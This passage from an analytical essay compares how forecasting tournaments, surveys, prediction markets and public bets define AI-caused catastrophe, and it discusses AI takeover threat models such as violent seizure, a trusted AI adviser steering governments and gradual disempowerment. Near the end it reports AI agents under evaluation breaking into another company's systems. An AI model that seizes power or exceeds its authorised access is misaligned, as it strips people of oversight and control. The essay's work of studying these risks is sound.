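These findings apply less well to AI systems that have already taken over. Unlike an asteroid or a virus, such a system could look for survivors, or design a better virus when people isolate themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats the loss of control of a superhuman AI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, because the system might transform Earth's environment out of indifference to people. He does not estimate how likely this is, and writes that researchers studying such unprecedented events must "fumble in the dark with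 what we have".

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, considers extinction by a rogue AI possible but extremely unlikely. They observe that one species usually drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and argue that AI at the time did none of these. People supply AI with its chips, electricity and buildings, so an AI that killed them would be like an animal that destroyed the plants producing its oxygen.

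For this to change, on their account, several things would first have to happen:

- Machines would have to run the whole economy that supports AI, including mining, shipping, chip factories, power stations and data centres.
- To kill large numbers of people directly, an AI would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.
- To do serious damage to the climate, it would need far more energy infrastructure than it had, and people decide whether to build that.

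The essay calls these steps checkpoints because people could notice each one and intervene. It also considers whether an AI might manipulate people into doing the work for it, and recommends the kind of training and software people already use against fraud.

The argument from dependence is a strong reason to think that an AI would not kill everyone while it still needed them, but it does not show that people would be safe afterwards. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might decide people were superfluous once machines ran the whole supply chain. Their checkpoints protect people only while people can still intervene, which they could not do after a takeover. An AI that seized power before its economy was fully automated could finish automating it by giving orders to human workers.

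During the Late Devonian, spreading plants changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to a mass extinction that destroyed three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this example to show that extinction doesn't depend on superior intelligence. It also shows that extinction doesn't depend on intent, which fits the pessimists' case.

### Which deaths would come quickly

Killing during the takeover itself would probably be quickest. An AI that has to kill people to win must do so before or soon after it wins, so most of these deaths would come within months. Finding the last scattered communities could take much longer. If a takeover began in 2048 and killed seven billion people within a year, the world would have ended by 2050 under the mass-death rule but would still be surviving under the extinction rule.

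How long people would have depends on how quickly AI systems can expand their industry. Suppose, for illustration, that it has to grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before Earth becomes unlivable. If it doubled every month, people would have ten months, and if it doubled every year, they would have ten years. If it doubled every twenty years, which is nearer the pace of the present world economy, they would have two centuries. Greenblatt estimates that a pause to move people into shelters would last under a month, but he does not say when the expansion would need to pause.

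Other routes could easily take decades. AI systems that still needed human workers would have to keep many of them alive until robots could replace them. The Sociable reports another possibility from the RAND study, in which one catastrophe leaves a much smaller population, so vulnerable that the next natural disaster kills everyone left. People might also dwindle over generations under rulers that neither harmed nor helped them. The Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* says, in a reply to a commenter, that any AI that had secured its power would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

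In Freitas-Groff's figures, the megafauna that died out after humans arrived did so over about 36,000 years. He shortens such periods because he assumes AGI would move faster than humans did. After this adjustment, his arithmetic averages give a 1 per cent chance of human extinction in the first ten years and 3.75 per cent in the first fifty. They put AGI's share of resources at 14 per cent after ten years and 16 per cent after fifty. Nearly all of the fifty-year total for control therefore comes in the first decade, but only about a quarter of the extinction risk does. This is weak evidence, because his geometric averages for control don't show the same pattern.

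### Why the delay matters for 2050

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers a way to describe the delay mathematically. Let *t* be the number of years since the takeover, and let *m*(*t*) be the *hazard* of extinction, the rate at which humanity would die out at that moment if it had survived until then. The probability that humans are still alive after *t* years is

*M*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*).

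If the hazard is constant, this simplifies to *M*(*t*) = exp(−*mt*), and the chance of survival falls by a fixed percentage every year. If the hazard is very high at first and then drops to zero, people who survive the dangerous period are safe for good.

A forecaster needs *M* at the deadline, which is the chance that humanity has survived until then. The model also calculates humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover, but that figure can be very misleading. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the example *M*(*t*) = 1/*t*. If that formula applies from the end of the first year, the chance of survival falls to one half by the end of the second, and eventual extinction is certain. Yet the expected lifespan is infinite, because small chances of extremely long survival raise the average without limit.

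Greenblatt gives the chance of extinction within 300 years but not how that chance is spread over time. The table below shows how much of a 25 per cent chance over the 300 years would fall before 2050, using three invented ways of spreading it.

| When the danger comes | Takeover in 2030 | Takeover in 2040 | Takeover in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first year | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Highest at first, with the hazard halving every ten years | 19% | 13% | 8% |
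| Constant for 300 years | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

For a takeover in 2045, the chance that everyone is dead by 2050 ranges from one in two hundred to one in four, even though the estimate for the whole 300 years stays the same. Two people who agree with every number in Greenblatt's notes could still give very different forecasts under the extinction rule, but not under the control rule.

The date of the takeover may also affect how quickly people die. AI systems that seized power in 2030 would have twenty years to kill everyone before 2050, but they would probably need human workers for some of that time. Systems that seized power in 2048, in a largely automated economy, might not need human workers even at the start, but they would have only two years.

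## What surveys, tournaments and bets count as the end of the world

Most surveys and tournaments about AI catastrophe use questions about deaths, because deaths are easier to check than who holds power. Several of the best-known figures therefore do not count a takeover that leaves billions of people alive, yet people quote some of them as if they covered every way AI could go badly wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

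The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, or experts in a relevant field. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the organisers split existential catastrophe into extinction and catastrophic risk and asked about each separately.

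According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, an AI catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of humans died because of AI within five years. Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or left fewer than 5,000 people. The medians below come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
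| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

If AI systems seized power in 2045 and only three billion people were alive in 2050, that would count as a catastrophe under the tournament's criteria, but not as an extinction. A takeover that killed 700 million of eight billion people would count as neither. A slow decline might not count either. If AI systems caused 1.5 per cent of the population to die each year, about 7 per cent would die in any five-year period, which is below the threshold for a catastrophe, but the population would halve in 46 years (ignoring births and other deaths).

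The gap between the two questions is much wider for superforecasters. Their median forecast for catastrophe by 2050 was about 24 times their median for extinction, whereas the experts' was between four and five times. The ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believed, but some of the teams' arguments would produce a gap like this. One argument was that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. That is a good reason to lower a forecast of extinction, but it has no bearing on whether AI systems would rule everyone else, which the organisers did not ask about.

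It is hard to know how far to trust either group, because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050. The organisers instead used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The participants who did best at this gave lower risks. The median for AI extinction by 2050 was 0.002 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.08 per cent among the top fifth of experts (only five people). But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know each other's opinions well.

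The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions, which had resolved by mid-2025. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, which gives no reason to prefer one group's forecasts for 2050. Both groups predicted at least one AI milestone too late. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, records that superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

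The superforecasters' low figures also partly reflect doubt about when advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

The smallest numbers are best read as rough estimates. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2050 at 0.3 per cent. Their medians for AI, nuclear war and natural disasters over the same period add up to only about 0.04 per cent, and their figure for pathogens, which runs to 2100, would add 0.012. Medians need not add up, and some forecasters may have had other dangers in mind, but the figure for all causes is still more than five times the sum of the others.

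People have since compared these forecasts with estimates of different things. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 5 per cent and Ord's 10 per cent alongside the extinction forecasts, but Carlsmith was estimating the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070, and Ord the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. Hadshar's notes warn that the definitions differ and that Ord's is broader. A reader who skipped the notes might conclude that Carlsmith considered extinction 13 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

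### A collapse lasting a million years

In April and May 2023 the institute followed up with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, including nine superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The participants read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

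The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted three outcomes:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the second outcome means permanently losing 99 per cent of the economy. If humanity had collapsed by 2100 but not died out, a judge would have to wait a million years to settle the question. Researchers can still use the definition to find out what people believe, but nobody could score a forecast of collapse.

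By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The highest final estimate among the sceptics, 2 per cent, was still below the lowest among the concerned, 2.4 per cent.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, one by moving some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover. This person may have been no more hopeful about AI than before, because a takeover with survivors does not count under this definition unless the economy or population also collapses. If three billion people lived on under AI rule, the population would be 3,000 times the definition's limit, and economic output could be growing rapidly.

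### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt raised this problem with the institute in 2024. He thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI takeover, so someone who put that risk at 40 per cent should report only about 10 per cent to the institute. He saw no reason why the economy would collapse or the population fall so low in a typical takeover. He expected an enormous economic boom, with some people kept alive as in his five scenarios.

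The concerned participants do not seem to have shared his view. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for existential catastrophe. If these medians describe a typical participant, that person thought well over half of such mass killings would end in extinction or permanent collapse. The highest final forecast for existential catastrophe was 55 per cent. Whoever gave it cannot have thought the definition covered only a quarter of existential catastrophes from AI, because the total probability would then be more than 100 per cent.

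Greenblatt accepted that the concerned group appeared to disagree with him. But the question about mass death can't show how much, because it also leaves out takeovers in which most people live. Someone who expected AI systems to gain power peacefully would have had no reason to count that in either answer. From the comparison, we can learn how often the concerned group expected mass killing to end in extinction or collapse, but very little about how often they expected a takeover without mass killing.

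The institute had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but could not write satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential. Its concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. That was a reasonable compromise for a study of why people disagree, but it means the concerned group's 20 per cent is an estimate of extinction or collapse, not of takeover.

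The sceptics' median forecast was a 1 per cent chance that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die, about eight times their forecast for existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons for that gap, including the difficulty of reaching people in remote areas. They also note that the two groups' forecasts of mass death still differed widely, so the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

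### More kinds of harm and more time

The groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included more outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance, and the median sceptic 30 per cent, that at least one of these would happen:

- AI causes human extinction, whether through misuse, by intention or by accident.
- Misaligned AI halves the human population.
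- Average human well-being falls below 4 out of 10 because of misaligned AI, accidents or misuse.

The institute changed the period and the outcomes at the same time, and the period may explain most of the agreement. The agreement therefore does not establish that the sceptics had been worried about takeovers with survivors all along. The median probability of more than 60 per cent of humanity dying by 2100 was still 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent among the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group concentrated its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. A sceptic could accept a 30 per cent chance over the thousand years and still be almost certain that the world will survive to 2050.

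Even this wider set leaves out loss of control. A takeover that cut the population from eight billion to three billion would count because it more than halved the population. But if AI systems took over peacefully and people rated their lives at 7 out of 10, the takeover would not count, even if people never regained power.

The participants did answer one question that was mainly about power. The institute asked in what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans in most economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 and 90 per cent. The typical sceptic therefore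 expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after building such systems.

The concerned group's date is before 2050, but this does not necessarily mean that they expected the world to have ended by then under the control rule, because people could have chosen to hand power to AI systems that looked after them well. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that not all participants would have regarded the change as bad. The typical concerned participant expected AI to be the main force by 2045 but gave only a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. To forecast takeover, the institute would have had to ask whether people would lose power against their will.

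The Forecasting Research Institute also used a definition of "AI takeover" in the project. In its summary, the institute acknowledges that this definition may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad, and that a better one might make the takeover forecasts more useful.

### The institute's 2026 forecasts

These figures are now several years old, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in which the institute asked how likely it was that a catastrophe caused by AI would kill, within a five-year period, more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of that period.

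The experts gave answers for two scenarios. In the *slow* scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the *rapid* scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for the two later dates, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30 per cent.

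In 2022 the tournament's AI experts forecast 5 per cent by 2050 and 12 per cent by 2100, close to the new figures for rapid progress. This similarity doesn't show that expert opinion has stayed the same, because the people are different and the tournament's experts were not told to assume any particular rate of progress. Getting a single figure for 2050 from the 2026 survey would also require knowing how likely each scenario is.

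The institute still uses a mass-death threshold of 10 per cent of humanity, so a takeover counts only if it reaches that death toll. Some experts thought that smaller disasters would alarm governments into action before AI could kill that many people. That argument is stronger for accidents and misuse than for a takeover, because governments would no longer be able to act after a takeover.

Some survey questions cover much smaller disasters. In the same survey, the institute asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts for whom a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion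 in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Headlines about "catastrophe" in these surveys mostly concern events that the world would easily survive under all three counting rules.

### Extinction or disempowerment

In its surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asks about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the autumn of 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, though only some of them received this question. Their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent.

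The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but a difference that large suggests that the wording matters a great deal. Neither version had a deadline, so neither gives a forecast for 2050.

A takeover with survivors counts here if the disempowerment is permanent and about as severe as extinction. Respondents have to judge the severity themselves, so one might include any future in which people have lost power for good, while another might include only those in which people live in misery. Each answer also combines the probabilities of extinction and disempowerment. A respondent who gives 4 per cent to extinction and 1 per cent to disempowerment reports the same 5 per cent as one who gives 1 per cent to extinction and 4 per cent to disempowerment.

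A smaller survey shows how differently people can read such a question. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential-risk work gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34, although most respondents had chosen to work on these dangers. One put extinction below 10 per cent and thought permanent disempowerment a much greater concern, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count people as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans like today's no longer existed. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives now.

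People use p(doom) more loosely still. Axios reports that some people mean extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios gives figures of about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 10 to 20 per cent from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and 99.99 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety. Amodei was describing "a catastrophic outcome", which would not necessarily kill anyone. Hinton said that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

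Two people listed with the same p(doom) of 20 per cent disagree about the risk of extinction if one means takeover and the other means extinction. If a quarter of takeovers leave nobody alive, as Greenblatt estimates, the first person's figure implies a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying in a takeover, compared with the second person's 20 per cent chance of extinction.

### Prediction markets

Forecasting sites usually choose the strictest form of the extinction rule. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, one question about human extinction resolves to "no" if the site's operators know of at least one human alive anywhere on 1 January 2030. The question takes its definition of a human from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. A human must either descend from people alive around the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or be able to have viable offspring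 with those people. The definition excludes AI systems and emulated minds.

Under these criteria, humanity would not count as extinct if a takeover left one couple alive in a zoo, but it would if everyone chose to upload their minds and gave up their bodies. One trader pointed out that in the second case the winners might still be around to collect.

Markets on extinction have a serious weakness. A trader who is sure that everyone will die has little reason to buy "yes", because nobody will be alive to enjoy the profit. Traders who expect survival don't have this problem. The market price is therefore likely to be too low as an estimate of the chance of extinction, even if every trader is sensible.

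Forecasts on different questions can also be hard to reconcile. To argue that extinction by 2030 was plausible, one Manifold trader multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, which are now out of date:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Weak general AI exists by the start of 2027 | 50% | 50% |
| Superintelligence follows within three years | 48% | 24% |
| The transition is a bad one | 50% | 12% |
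| An AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of people goes on to kill at least 95 per cent | 75% | 9% |
| A fall of 95 per cent in the population leads to extinction | 40% | 3.6% |

Metaculus at the time gave a 1.4 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, which is lower even though it covers 70 more years. The trader thought 3.6 per cent was too low because the steps were likely to be correlated. But the calculation leaves out a step between the third and the fourth. Metaculus called a transition positive if widely held moral ideals directed the dominant influence over history. A transition could fail that test without killing anybody, so the calculation assumes that every bad transition kills at least a tenth of humanity. If only one in four did, the total would fall to 0.9 per cent. The trader admitted the steps did not fit together exactly.

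The running total after three steps is 12 per cent, which is closer to the control rule than to either of the rules that count deaths. Much of the fall from 12 to 3.6 per cent comes from the remaining chance that people survive.

### Caplan's bets

Some people have bet money on the end of the world. The optimist pays first, because the pessimist could not collect after the world ended. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote.

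Under Yudkowsky's terms, the world has ended if no biological humans are left on the surface of the Earth and an AI that no human controls is diverting nearly all of humanity's *cosmic endowment* to things of little humane value. The cosmic endowment is all the resources in space that people might one day have used. Yudkowsky says this endowment is what he actually cares about, and that a third party should decide ambiguous cases mainly by what has happened to it. This is close to Ord's idea of lost potential.

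But the terms include an exception under which Caplan wins if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky says he included it because he thinks human survival is what Caplan predicts and cares about. Misaligned AI systems could seize every star within reach, and Yudkowsky would still owe the $200 if they left three billion people on Earth. The exception matters little if Yudkowsky is right that a takeover would kill everyone, but it would make the bet much worse for someone with Greenblatt's views.

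The bet's terms differ from an ordinary extinction rule in some unlikely cases. If AI systems ruined the Earth's surface and moved everyone to shelters in space, humanity would not be extinct, but Yudkowsky could win because no biological humans would be left on the surface. He could not win if AI systems killed everyone and went on to build a civilisation of great humane value, because they would not have wasted the cosmic endowment. Caplan would also win if a person deliberately used an obedient AI to end the world in a particular way.

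The stakes reveal less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than they seem to. Let *r* be the annual real interest rate, *n* the number of years before repayment, and *p* the probability that the world ends. Someone who receives a sum now and repays twice as much if the world survives breaks even when

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)ⁿ / 2.

For a bet lasting 13 years at a real interest rate of 2 per cent, *p* is about 35 per cent. At 5.5 per cent it is roughly zero, because the pessimist could double the money by investing it, so Caplan regards the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent. Yudkowsky also bet because he wanted the world to survive and hoped to take advantage of Caplan's record of winning every public bet.

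### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has made two similar bets. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the first. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs were still alive at the end of 2027.

This criterion is easier to check than human extinction, but it depends on the survival of one family. Grilo would win if a takeover killed five billion people but one of Colbourn's heirs lived, and lose if it killed all the heirs but left three billion other people alive. The first outcome is more probable with any likely number of heirs, so the bet works much like one on extinction. Grilo had put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million, and worried more about whether Colbourn would pay. He needed to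 expect at least 60 per cent of the repayment for the bet to be worthwhile, assuming that his own investments would grow by 5 per cent a year after inflation.

In 2026 Colbourn accepted the terms that Yudkowsky had agreed to in 2017. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Colbourn $250, in return for which Colbourn will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. If Caplan wins, he will double his money in under four years, a real return of more than 19 per cent a year. With a real interest rate of 2 per cent, Colbourn would need to believe there is at least a 46 per cent chance that the world will end by that date to break even. Caplan argues that a pessimist should still prefer the later bet, because AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

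Colbourn's estimates show how much a p(doom) depends on its conditions. Before the first bet, he told Grilo that doom was about 90 per cent likely if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, and that AGI was zero to five years away. In the discussion that followed he called the world "maybe 60% doomed", and elsewhere he gave about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next five years. These estimates can be consistent, because the first assumes that AGI exists and the last has a deadline. Quoting only the 90 per cent figure would make him sound much more certain than he was.

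Colbourn also said he had bet mainly to signal how seriously he took the danger. One commenter objected that people can learn less about a bettor's beliefs from bets made for publicity. Others thought he could have borrowed more cheaply, but he replied that he had no stable income and could not get a bank loan. Although the bets are good evidence that he is worried, it is hard to infer from them exactly how worried he is.

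The table applies each criterion to two possible AI takeovers, both before the relevant deadline. The first cuts the population from just over eight billion to three billion within five years. In the second, AI systems permanently take all power against people's will, and almost nobody dies.

| Forecast or bet | What counts | Figures | Three billion survivors | Almost no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
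| 2022 tournament: catastrophe | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2050: superforecasters 0.73%, experts 5% | Counts | Does not count |
| 2022 tournament: extinction | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2050: superforecasters 0.03%, experts 1.1% | Does not count | Does not count |
| 2023 collaboration: existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a million years with output under $1 trillion or fewer than a million people | By 2100: sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% | Does not count | Does not count |
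| 2023 collaboration: mass death | AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | By 2100: sceptics 1%, concerned 32% | Counts, narrowly | Does not count |
| 2023 collaboration: wider harms | Extinction, population halved, or well-being below 4 out of 10 | Over 1,000 years: sceptics 30%, concerned 40% | Counts | Counts only if well-being falls far enough |
| 2023 collaboration: AI as the main force | AI has displaced humans, with or without their consent | Median year: sceptics 2450, concerned 2045 | Counts | Counts |
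| 2026 expert panel | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2050: 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid | Counts | Does not count |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction, or disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe | No deadline: 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Counts if permanent and severe enough | Depends on what the respondent considers severe |
| p(doom) | Whatever the speaker has in mind | From 10% to 99.99% among the people named above | Depends on the speaker | Depends on the speaker |
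| Manifold and Metaculus extinction questions | No living humans | Older Metaculus figure: 1.4% by 2100 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Caplan's bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn | No biological humans on the Earth's surface, and the cosmic endowment wasted | Pessimist repays double if the world survives to 2030 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Grilo's bet with Colbourn | Colbourn and all his heirs are dead | Colbourn repays double if any of them survives 2027 | Does not count, unless they all die | Does not count |

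## Whether a takeover that leaves people alive could be recognised and dated

Few of these surveys and bets would count a takeover in which almost nobody died, partly because it is hard to write a question about power that anyone could settle afterwards. To apply the control rule to the takeover of 2045, a judge must find out who is in charge, whether people agreed to it, and whether they could ever reverse it.

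### Why the institute dropped Ord's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem while planning its 2023 study. After a few expert interviews and some discussion, it dropped a definition close to Ord's and settled for extinction or collapse.

To identify an "unrecoverable dystopia", a judge has to decide that a society is bad enough to be a dystopia, which people dispute even about existing countries, and know that it will never recover. To identify lost potential, which the institute found even harder, she has to compare the future people face with all the futures they might have had. Under the institute's test for collapse, she could at least measure output and population to tell whether a collapse had begun.

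### Greenblatt's test

In his 2024 exchange with the institute, Greenblatt suggested asking about power directly. Under his test, AI systems have taken over if they are in control, could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to, and were not intended by anyone as successors. Systems that people did appoint also count if those people would later think it much better to have kept control or appointed better-aligned systems. He regretted that the test had to be so complicated. The institute thought that asking what AI systems could do to people was a helpful direction for future questions.

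Because the test concerns what AI systems could do, it covers AI rulers that treat people kindly. But the systems must also be "in control", which requires more than the power to kill. An American president could order a nuclear strike that killed hundreds of millions of people, but he does not rule the world. A judge who knows that an AI system could kill that many people still has to decide whether it is in control.

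A violent takeover would be easy to recognise and date. If AI systems defeated the world's armies in 2045 and killed billions of people, it would be clear that they could kill and that nobody had appointed them. Survivors could date the takeover to within a few months, but they could not know whether it was permanent.

A trusted adviser is much harder to judge. Suppose that by 2045 every large government consults the same AI system about budgets, appointments and defence. Ministers are free to reject its advice but have not done so for six years, because the advice has been good. It commands no soldiers, but it drafts the orders that ministers sign. Perhaps it could get millions of people killed by recommending a series of steps that no official fully understood, but it has never tried, so nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it could.

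Whether the governments would regret appointing the AI adviser depends on its goals. If it is slowly steering the world towards something they would reject, they have lost control of the future. But in 2050 this might look exactly the same as having a very good adviser whose goals match theirs.

Deference to an AI system is not enough to show that it has taken over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, treats deference as neither a problem in itself nor a sign of disempowerment. A patient who always follows her doctor's advice has not lost control of her life, as long as she could find another doctor.

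*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a way to make this precise for one person and one adviser. It defines disempowerment at time *t* as

Dis*ₜ* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(advised)*ₜ*].

Here *V*(alone) is how well the person could have done without the adviser, and E[*V*(advised)*ₜ*] is how well they can expect to do with it. Both use the person's original aims as the standard. The model separately tracks how well the person could still do by their own choices. Under the model's assumptions, this fallback gets worse as the adviser's influence grows, even if the person's aims stay the same.

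Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would have scored 60 on its own and scores 80 with the adviser. Its disempowerment is then minus 20, meaning that it is better off. But if it has let its own experts go, it might now score only 30 without the adviser. A judge who looked only at results would see a success and miss that the government could no longer refuse the adviser without doing much worse. She could measure this fallback score only by having the government do without the adviser for a while. Even then, she would miss any change in what ministers wanted, which the model leaves out.

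The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation were losses of control but not takeovers. When agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, people had lost control of those agents, at least on the UN panel's broad definition, but not of either company or any government, and they could still investigate and decide how to respond. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts such events by severity. A *deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, a *bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and a *strict* one is permanent and as severe as possible. The break-in was at most bounded,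 whereas a permanent takeover might count as strict even if most people survived it.

### Losing power without a seizure

People could also lose control of the future without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed people in order to work. If AI systems can do what people do, that need disappears.

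For over a century, about 60 per cent of output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. If AI systems do most of the work, wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with them, but beliefs that AI systems create and spread would not depend on human communities to survive.

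States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. A government with automated industry, police and administration would need them much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

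People could lose control without AI systems plotting against anyone, if each firm or ministry hands over work because its competitors are doing so. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. People might grow richer for a long time while their influence shrank, and the growing wealth could hide that loss.

Under the control rule, the world has ended if this loss becomes permanent, but there is no obvious date for it. Suppose people make 90 per cent of important decisions themselves in 2030, and the share falls by two percentage points a year. A forecaster who thinks control is lost at 60 per cent will say the world ended in 2045, while one who sets the threshold at 40 per cent will say 2055. They will disagree about whether the world survived to 2050, even though they agree about everything that happened.

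Nobody knows where the threshold should be or how to measure the share. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several indicators, including AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how complicated laws have become, but it leaves the tipping points to future research. Official records may not help much. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone, so records could name a human for every decision long after humans had stopped making them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military systems may decrease too subtly to detect before people have given up their authority. It suggests that studies tracking the same systems over many years might find the trend in time.

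Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and that the feedback in them only ever makes things worse. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrived. If he is right, historians might be able to use a strike, a ban or a war to date the takeover.

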